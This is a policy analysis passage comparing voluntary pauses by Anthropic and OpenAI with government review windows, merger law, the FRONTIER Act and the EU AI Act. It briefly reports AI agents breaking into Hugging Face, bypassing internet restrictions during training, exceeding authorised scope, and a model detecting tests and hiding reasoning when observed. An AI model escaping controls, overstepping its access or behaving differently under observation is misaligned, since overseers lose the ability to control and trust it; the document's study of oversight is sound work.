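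This argument holds even if a developer is unwilling to stop. Project Glasswing can help repair software whether or not Anthropic ever sells a Mythos model to everyone, and studies of GPT-2 helped people recognise generated text even though OpenAI published every version. Adner and Levinthal value such trial and discovery, and object only when a firm also claims the protection against loss that comes from being able to stop.

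Gradual change can make it harder to see where to stop. The credibility of GPT-2's text rose by 0.65 points between the second and third sizes but by only 0.19 between the third and fourth. Anyone who compared the largest version only with the previous one would have seen little reason for concern. A series of models can become far more dangerous even though each release looks like a small step. Comparing every version with a fixed standard, or with the first version, would reduce this problem.

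Society also adapts only if someone does the work. A company that discovers a fault in its software has to write a fix, and its customers have to install it. If this takes six months and the next stage starts after three weeks, the warning will help few customers in time.

Learning from users works best for harms that are common, visible and limited, such as flattery or a filter that blocks harmless work, and works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose one user in a million would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. A preview with 10,000 randomly chosen users has about a 99 per cent chance of including no such person, and a preview for vetted partners is designed to exclude such people. A preview without such an attempt would therefore provide almost no evidence about the danger, and the first clear evidence after a wider release could be an attack. For harms like these, a developer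 needs to test deliberately for the dangerous ability and have the results before any outside user gets access.

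## Delays that developers impose on themselves

A developer that needs time for such tests can delay its own decisions without waiting for a law. Anthropic planned two such delays in the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI stopped work several times after its models misbehaved.

### Six weeks before training and 14 days after it

Amodei's essay of 30 November describes both of Anthropic's delays. The company postponed pre-training, the first stage of a training run, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by then. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

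Anthropic wanted the extra time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches people's intentions and values. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, in-house replacements for outside software, and better training data. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

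Delaying training is a good way to prevent theft of a model's weights, because they do not exist yet. It is less useful for judging the model's behavior, which cannot be tested before training.

The 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors comes after training, when there is a model to test. Amodei compares such waits to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction from speeding up uncontrollably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

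The Russian-language InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) calls the 14 days a "cooling period", but they lack a withdrawal right. The five questions that define a cooling-off period have these answers for the two delays:

| Question | Six-week delay | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Who may withdraw? | Anthropic, which can postpone the run again | Nobody named |
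| Until when? | January, with no stated limit on extensions | 14 days after training |
| On what grounds? | Dissatisfaction with safety and security progress | None, because nobody has the right |
| At what price? | More lost time, while rivals continue | None for withdrawal; the wait itself costs two weeks of research with the newest model |
| What happens if nobody acts? | Training starts in January | Research use starts on the fifteenth day |

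The six-week delay comes closer to a cooling-off period because Anthropic still has a decision to make in January. But the company alone will judge whether it is satisfied, and it has not published a standard others could use to check that judgement. The people making it will also know what each further week of delay costs the company.

### What the 14-day rule leaves open

Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, but that would change the rule for every model rather than hold back one model after a bad result. In the law he proposes, the wait would last 60 to 90 days and a qualified agency could extend it. Accounts of the voluntary version don't mention anyone with that power or any finding that would require an extension. If a tester discovered on the thirteenth day that a model had deceived its supervisors, managers could wait longer, but the rule would not require them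 to.

Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, which is sensible because it lets staff study the model during the wait. But some research fits both the exempt and the restricted categories. A better set of training tasks, for example, might make the next model both more honest and better at programming. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt. The essay suggests that an outside evaluator could judge this, but according to Tech Trenches, it does not say that anyone will check the wait or publish a log of the work staff used the model for.

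Ordinary programming raises a similar problem. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. A ban on capability research would presumably let a new model write code for a billing page, but it is less clear whether the ban would let it repair the software that will train its successor.

A copy saved near the end of training may be almost as useful for research as the final model. If the 14 days start only when training ends, staff could use such a copy before then unless the rule also covers it.

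Even a strict version might not slow AI progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the forecasting group AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126, because researchers kept working with the previous system, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that a longer delay, of an extra year or two, could greatly reduce the risk. The forecasts depend on highly uncertain assumptions, but the reason for the small effect is plausible.

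A delay can be useful even if it hardly slows progress. Judging by the formula for the value of a delay, much depends on how fast testers learn and whether anyone acts on what they find. Two weeks of intensive tests might reveal a fault that staff would otherwise notice only after the model had helped build the next one.

### Whether Anthropic paused releases too

Press accounts disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, treated the training delay as a pause in the next model's release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also opened by linking the six-week delay to the public release.

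The passages of the essay that Johnson quotes show that Anthropic did pause releases, but as a separate step. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that screen requests for misuse, which delayed some launches. He also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

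The six weeks apply only to the start of training. The release pause has a condition but no fixed length, and the internal delay restricted a single model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the training delay from the release pause, and notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months. The latest were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. The word "recently" leaves unclear whether the pause began before or after that date.

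The release pause may matter more to the public than the training delay. It holds back models that already exist, at the last point when Anthropic can still keep them from general users. Its purpose is also clearer, because a classifier's error rate is easier to measure than a company's satisfaction with its security. Amodei said the classifiers had not met the standard that more capable models require. Publishing that standard would let outsiders judge whether the pause ended for the right reason.

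### Three stops at OpenAI

OpenAI's delays in 2026 mostly followed bad news. In July its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

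The August pause ended when training resumed, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after the largest run restarted. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* says the company used the delay to tighten security and run more safety tests. Researchers found that about half the time, Astra could detect that they were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The delay came with no rule for what to do if the tests were inconclusive, and by 80,000 Hours' account, OpenAI released the model even though the testers said they could not determine whether it was safe.

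In September another agent got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any work in which those models used tools. The company said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. There seems to be no clear public account of when or how this pause ended.

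Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU's list of the year's incidents, published two months later, includes the halt but does not mention a resumption.

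This was the closest of the three to using a withdrawal right. OpenAI had planned a release, tests gave it a reason not to go ahead, and it cancelled while it still controlled the model. The public does not know who inside OpenAI could insist on cancelling, or whether the researchers would have succeeded without a summer of embarrassing incidents.

Stopping after an incident has a practical advantage over a planned delay, because staff know what went wrong and can try to reproduce the fault and check whether they have fixed it. But somebody may already have suffered the consequences, as Hugging Face did. Anthropic's planned delays do not depend on an incident, and perhaps no single one prompted its six-week delay, though the summer before had given the company plenty of reasons to delay, including problems of its own. In July it disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during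 tests.

### What it costs to wait alone

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. As 80,000 Hours explains, every week that one company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter stating that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

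Some evidence suggests that delaying a release does weaken a developer's competitive position. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company wants credit for what it gave up. Google, meanwhile, introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

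Anthropic's share price is not a useful guide to how expensive investors thought the delay was. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. But according to Tech Trenches, a major index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

A simple game shows why a laboratory might go ahead even if it would prefer everyone to wait. Suppose laboratories A and B have each finished a model, and the payoffs are these invented numbers. Each laboratory that waits makes a serious accident less likely. An accident would hurt both through lawsuits and lost trust, so each wait is worth 3 to each laboratory. A laboratory that waits loses 2 in postponed revenue. If only one waits, the other also takes customers worth 4 from it.

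| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −3, B gets 7 |
| A goes ahead | A gets 7, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B waits, A gets 7 by going ahead and only 4 by waiting. If B goes ahead, A gets 0 by doing the same and loses 3 by waiting. A should therefore go ahead in either case, and so should B. Both then get 0, although each would have gotten 4 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

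The result depends on the numbers. If b is the safety benefit to each laboratory from one wait, c the cost of postponed revenue and s the value of the lost customers, a laboratory does better by going ahead whenever:

c + s > b

If s fell from 4 to 0.5, waiting would become the better choice whatever the rival did. Anthropic's 14-day rule may come close to this situation because it applies only to research. The company could in principle sell a new model while it waited to use it in research on the next one. A company acting alone would find it much harder to keep to a six-month ban on using or selling the model.

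The competition objection is therefore strongest against long waits that customers notice. It is also made from the company's point of view. The payoffs leave out most of the harm to people outside the two laboratories, and a wait that loses money for the company can still be worthwhile for society as a whole. Even in the example, the two laboratories' combined payoff rises from 0 to 4 when A alone waits, although B's payoff rises by more than 4 and A's falls.

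Some people think a company building something that might kill everyone has a duty to stop, whether or not its rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this position "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He favours a global pause but thinks this strategy could leave the world worse off if no such pause happens, partly because it discourages careful people from working at the companies that continue. Zvi replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone who keeps building needs an exceptionally good reason. The game cannot settle their dispute, because a duty to stop would apply even to a laboratory that expected to lose by stopping.

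### Getting rivals to wait as well

Amodei relies on companies' self-interest as well as self-sacrifice. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it because it attracts good staff and favourable attention. He says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

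In the example, suppose a laboratory that goes ahead while its rival waits loses recruits and goodwill worth 4. Its payoff falls from 7 to 3, so it would now rather wait too. But if its rival goes ahead, it is still better off doing the same. Reputation can therefore make waiting stable once both laboratories expect it, but it doesn't give either a reason to be the first to wait.

Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes this but argues that neither company has provided the full access it promised. He also thinks that a company that races to stay ahead so that others will copy its safety practices encourages them to race too. Amodei acknowledges this tension. On the day Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, OpenAI called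 for limits on superintelligence, but according to Tech Trenches its statement included no threshold or timetable.

Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has said the company might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, as 80,000 Hours notes. If several companies had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to relax their rules.

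If all the leading laboratories waited 14 days after finishing each model, none would gain on the others by skipping the wait. Each could wait on its own schedule, which might be fairer than a shared calendar, because a pause in November would set back a company about to launch a model more than one that had launched in October. Someone would also need to verify when each model was finished, which evaluators inside the companies could do.

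A shared wait still leaves the problem of companies that don't take part. If Gould and Bostock's estimate is right, a 60-day wait would use up about 35 to 70 per cent of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers. The loss would be smaller if those developers depended on American models and slowed down too. Amodei also wants stricter export controls to protect the lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown and that China described the call as a "Cold War playbook".

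*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, offers a more detailed way to stop together. Its scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
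5. Developers resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The third step addresses the competition objection because a laboratory that finds a danger can fix it without being overtaken by its rivals. The laboratory may also be less tempted to hide what it found. But a developer that is far behind would benefit from any pause by the leaders and might push for one on weak evidence, so the tests would have to be good enough to reject false alarms.

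Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. The first relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they use a common auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. The fourth relies on a legal duty to test and pause.

The second and third versions are the most exposed to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An agreement to delay products could look like a cartel, and a good motive may not protect it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence that public safety justified their agreement not to compete on price. Alaga and Schuett regard antitrust as one of the main obstacles to their scheme. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging"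 and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The first version largely avoids this problem if the companies really decide separately, but public pressure may be too weak to keep them waiting. The fourth avoids it because the companies would be obeying a law. This helps explain why Amodei wants legislation, including a government power to block models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that just one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

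### Who gains from a shared limit

Critics suspect that companies call for shared limits partly because they would benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues in comments reproduced by Freedom Bunker that established laboratories can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage.

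The proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which would exclude small companies selling applications but include newcomers trying to catch up. These newcomers would face the same tests and the same 60-to-90-day wait with far less money than Anthropic, which raised $81bn when it listed its shares in November. They may also depend more on using each new model to build the next. These disadvantages are a good reason to make the tests cheap for smaller developers or to fund them publicly. They are a weaker reason to exempt newcomers, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

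Other critics point to timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. The November essay appeared 11 days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches sees a pattern but admits that it cannot prove anyone planned the dates. Anthropic raises money and launches products so often that many of its essays will appear close to a funding round or a launch.

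Tech Trenches' complaint about verification is more serious. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company decides when its safety work is good enough. In October, Anthropic's prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. But that gives outsiders evidence only that Anthropic delayed training, not of what would make it delay again in January.

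Some people who distrust Anthropic want stricter limits than it is asking for. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its listing. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, so a 14-day wait would be far too little for them, whatever Anthropic's motives.

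Outsiders can't easily establish a sponsor's motives, and a rule that benefits its sponsor may also benefit the public. They can more easily check whether the rule would constrain the sponsor too. A delay that Anthropic alone can define, shorten and declare complete constrains it very little. If an independent evaluator recorded the end of each training run, monitored the exempt research and published any breach, Anthropic would have more to lose by breaking its promise, and its rivals would have better reason to believe that promise.

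## Review windows held by governments

Since the 1970s, the United States has made companies wait for a government review before completing large mergers. Merger review is useful for judging the newer review windows for AI because it has fixed dates, a standstill duty and fines.

### How merger review works

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, firms planning a merger above a certain value must follow these steps:

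1. Both firms notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and the buyer pays a fee.
2. The firms wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a public cash offer for shares.
3. If the firms ask and the agencies see no problem, the agencies can end the wait early.
4. If the agency handling the deal has doubts, it can demand more documents and data before the wait ends. This "second request" extends the wait until 30 days after the firms have complied, which often takes months.
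5. If the agency still objects, it normally has to ask a court to stop the merger. If it does nothing, the firms may go ahead.

The buyer can also withdraw its filing and refile within two business days without paying again, which gives the agency another 30 days. Firms do this to avoid a second request, because waiting another month may cost them less than collecting the documents.

The agencies issue second requests in about 2 per cent of reported deals, so most firms wait a month or less and only the few doubtful cases face long investigations. A window for AI models could likewise impose a short wait on every model and a longer one on models that do badly in early tests. Under the earlier formula, a higher chance of harm also justifies a longer wait.

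Firms that act before the waiting period ends can be liable for more than $50,000 a day. In January 2025 three oil companies, XCL Resources, Verdun Oil and EP Energy, agreed to pay $5.6m, a record for this offence. During the waiting period, the buyers had taken over some of EP Energy's business decisions and halted some of its drilling. The waiting period therefore restricts what firms do as well as when they can close the deal. For an AI developer, the equivalent offence might be giving customers access to a model, or using it to train its successor, before the review ends. The oil companies' fine was small compared with the deal's price of about $1.4bn, and a similar fine would hardly deter a large AI laboratory.

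Antitrust agencies can also challenge a merger after the waiting period ends, although breaking up a merged firm is difficult. Nobody can retrieve published model weights, so a government reviewing an open-weight release has to find any problems before the review window closes.

### Thirty days before release to partners

The closest American equivalent for AI is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is dated 2 June and was published in the Federal Register on 5 June. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) implies that President Trump signed it on 1 June, but the official text is authoritative.

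The order requires federal agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

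The length of the window was contentious. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump called off a planned signing on 21 May. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

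Merger review and the order both use a 30-day period, but they have little else in common. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order contains no penalty for developers that opt out and no power to delay or block a release. If the government found a serious danger on day 20, it could ask the developer to wait, but the order would not require the developer to do so. The order also does not provide for an extension if the test results are unclear.

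The government still has influence because it is a large customer for AI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much it sets up, including the classified tests and a government-managed review window. Hayes and colleagues expect voluntary terms to appear in government contracts and security guidance. A developer that wanted to sell to federal agencies might then have little choice but to accept them.

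The 30-day window opens before a model goes to outside partners, which is early enough to prevent the mistake Meta made with LLaMA. It does not restrict internal deployment, so a developer could use the model to build its successor throughout the 30 days and still comply.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order does not require the agencies to publish the framework, and the test is classified, so outsiders would find it hard to check whether the agencies met the deadline and how the framework works in practice.

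### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

The government had already intervened in a release before the framework was due. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 15 days after Altman's message.

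This went further in one way than the order, which describes the government and the developer choosing partners together. Approving each customer lets officials decide who benefits from the model first, and a company they leave out may not know whom to ask for an explanation.

OpenAI was responding to a request and could presumably have refused. But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 only 12 days earlier, and that model was still unavailable, so refusing may have seemed risky.

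The preview shows that a government can obtain a short delay without a statute, but it provides much less evidence that the delay was useful. Officials published no standard for ending the preview and no account of what they learned from it. The general release may have followed reassuring tests, repairs to the model, or a decision by officials that two weeks was long enough.

Stan describes the request as the first time the American government asked a domestic AI company to restrict a launch in advance. But several weeks earlier, thezvi had reported in *AI #167* that the White House vetoed wider access to Anthropic's Mythos. Both accounts can be true if widening a preview does not count as a launch, but informal vetoes had evidently started before GPT-5.6.

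### A deadline without a veto

On the day of the order, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law. Khan explains that the plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

Merging firms may also go ahead if the agencies let the waiting period expire. But an agency running out of time can make a second request, and one that finds a problem can go to court. CAISI would have neither option under OpenAI's plan. A developer with a bad result could still release the model, though it might face bad publicity, lose government sales or be sued if the model later caused harm. Khan thinks the plan would have to rely on legal liability for enforcement, but it covers liability in a single principle.

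The deadline protects developers from an agency whose staff shortages could otherwise hold up every model indefinitely. But it also gives them a reason to slow the evaluation by providing access late or taking a long time to answer questions. Merger law deals with this by starting the last 30 days only once the firms have supplied what the agency asked for. An AI law could start the deadline period once evaluators have a working copy of the final model and the information they need to test it.

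Khan also objects to the order in which the plan would take effect. Congress could override state AI laws immediately, but CAISI would need years to develop some of its tests. Meanwhile, developers could be free of the state rules without facing a working federal evaluation.

### Power to stop a model after a finding

The *FRONTIER Act*, a House of Representatives bill from Jay Obernolte with a text dated 22 July 2026, would give the government strong powers to stop a model but no waiting period in which to decide whether to use them.

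A developer would have to publish a report on a new model's risks, but could release the model at the same time. The largest developers, a group that includes companies with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside body to assess their safety work at least every six months. The assessments would cover internal use, but developers would not have to wait for one before releasing a model.

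The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of catastrophe includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn in damage. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
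2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it for up to 90 days at a time after making new findings.

The deadlines put pressure on the government. If a developer requested a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. If it expired first, the developer could resume, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order based on the same facts.

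Anyone bound by an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10m a day for violating it, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This is a serious attempt to address successor training, which an order covering only public access would miss.

The bill would be much less effective for open weights, because a developer could publish its report and its weights at the same time, making any emergency order too late. The government might have some warning, because large developers would have to send summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. But a model could finish training and be released between two summaries. A short notice period before any open-weight release would give the Secretary time to use the emergency power.

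### Amodei's proposal

Before the FRONTIER Act appeared, Amodei had asked for stronger powers than the June order gave. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a full day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Khan compares Anthropic's accompanying framework to aviation safety because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

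His November essay extends this power to training. According to WPXI, he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. Developers would also have to wait the proposed 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research on its successors.

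Every new frontier model would have to wait, but the government would block only those that fell short on safety. Together, the wait and the power to block would come closer to merger review than any of the other American proposals, because the government would have a fixed period, a way to extend it and the power to act on what it found.

If officials were deciding whether to block training rather than a release, they would have no model to test, so they would have to judge the plans, the developer's security and the results of earlier models.

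As Zvi notes, Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes broad federal pre-emption, which would stop states from adopting their own rules. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including outside audits and incident reporting. Developers would gain a single set of rules, but states could do less to compensate if the federal system failed.

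### What European law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act imposes no waiting period on general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6. A provider must prepare technical documents and meet other duties before placing one on the market, but it does not need permission.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The notice may arrive long before release, but it does not start a review period or prevent the provider from using or releasing the model.

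Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories should also give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model. They may send the full report up to 15 business days later if they provide a shorter one first and act in good faith. The AI Office may therefore receive the full report after the public has started using the model.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can act after a model is released, including by requiring the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This works much better for hosted models than for open weights. The Act will also require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before sale. Many providers can do this assessment themselves, and it has no fixed waiting period.

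The lack of a standstill was a choice, since the Union's own merger law forbids firms to complete large mergers before clearance. The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Length of the wait | Can the government get more time? | Is there a standstill? | What happens if the government does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | 30 days | Yes, with a second request | Yes | The merger may go ahead |
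| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | Only if the developer agrees | No | The release may go ahead |
| OpenAI's plan | Until the evaluation or its deadline | No | On release, until the deadline | The release may go ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | None before release | Orders are renewable | Only under an order | The release may go ahead, and existing orders lapse |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days | Yes | On research into successors | The research may begin |
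| EU AI Act | None | No window to extend | No | The release may go ahead |

In every row, the act may go ahead if the government does nothing. None of these arrangements gives a developer's board, staff or customers a right to withdraw a decision, so they are review windows or emergency powers rather than cooling-off periods. A developer can change its mind during any of them, as it could without them.

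### Who watches the reviewer

Critics worry that officials would use such powers for political reasons. Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave well and none on the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over it. Hayes and colleagues report a similar concern about the June order, that the government could disadvantage companies that have fallen out of favour if it helps decide who gets early access.

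The Fable 5 order gave these critics an example. thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quotes Dean Ball as saying he could not tell whether the government was using the law to attack Anthropic or was just extremely hawkish about national security. thezvi's *AI #173* says the supposed bypass amounts to asking the model to fix insecure code, and reports officials' complaints that Amodei argued with them by phone instead of shutting the model down.

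thezvi also predicted that Anthropic could not fix the problem, because a model that repairs security faults has to be able to find them. He was partly wrong, since Anthropic's new classifier stops nearly all uses of the reported method, but the harmless requests it also blocks support his view that a fix would make the model worse at programming.

A formal procedure would reduce the room for abuse. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for ending the order and any repair that could help. The government would have to tell Congress within three days and publish final orders, with some redactions. It could not use other laws to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

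The procedure has two weak points. A government could claim to be acting on other grounds, such as protecting American technology from foreign rivals, and the dispute would then be about its motives. The bill also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, well within the 45-day limit for a provisional order. A government could therefore remove a model for several weeks and restore it before a judge had considered the evidence. Allowing an urgent court hearing within a few days would address this better than requiring officials to write longer explanations.

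A window that applies to every model above a published threshold gives officials fewer chances to single out one company. They could still show favouritism by ending some waits early, extending others or choosing the trusted partners. The June order's test for covered models is classified, so a developer would find it hard to show that officials had treated a competitor more leniently.

### Whether agencies could keep up

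The quality of a review depends on the reviewers and their tests. The number of models is probably manageable. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that found a median gap of 49 days between a leading laboratory's frontier releases in early 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. If the roughly five frontier laboratories that Khan counts each kept the 2026 pace, they would together release about 37 models a year. The government would then be reviewing about three models at any time with a 30-day window, or about nine with a 90-day window. Many of these releases might fall below the threshold.

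The American merger agencies handle far more filings, usually around 2,000 or more a year. But they have decades of cases to guide them, and they can clear most deals quickly because the firms hardly compete. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop such measures with the companies it was supposed to evaluate. The government has useful classified knowledge about weapons, but its testers would need security clearances and agreements between agencies to use it.

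These problems are a reason to start with risks that testers can already measure reasonably well. The June order does this by basing its threshold on cyber capabilities. A law could add other risks as tests improved, and developers could pay fees to fund the work, as merging firms do. Khan suggests that because there are so few laboratories, government evaluation could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

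More staff would not help an agency that had to decide before it had a valid test. In that case, a missed deadline under OpenAI's plan would let through a model that nobody understood, while an unlimited extension could block a harmless one for years. Merger law avoids both outcomes by making the agency take an unresolved dispute to court, but judges would lack the same evidence about an AI model.

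### What a government delay costs

Hayes and colleagues point out that if a new model fixes a known security flaw in the current one, a 30-day hold leaves customers with the flaw for another month. Small companies may have to divert engineers to work around it. Most customers would face the same delay, so it would not by itself put them at a disadvantage to one another, but those with early access would gain an advantage over the rest.

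A 30-day window takes up about 61 per cent of the 49-day gap between releases, up from about 18 per cent of the gap in 2023. However, a developer can continue to work on later models during the review, so it could still release a model every 49 days, each a month later than it otherwise would. The window is more disruptive if the wait also applies to research on successors, as in Amodei's proposal, because a delay to one model may then delay the next.

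Foreign competitors might gain from the delay. R&D World reports that Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek all released open models within about three weeks in April. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told the publication that small models could not yet do independent cybersecurity work, so the order would not cover them for now. He sees the rapid pace of releases as a reason for reviews, since without reviews nobody would have time to measure the risks.

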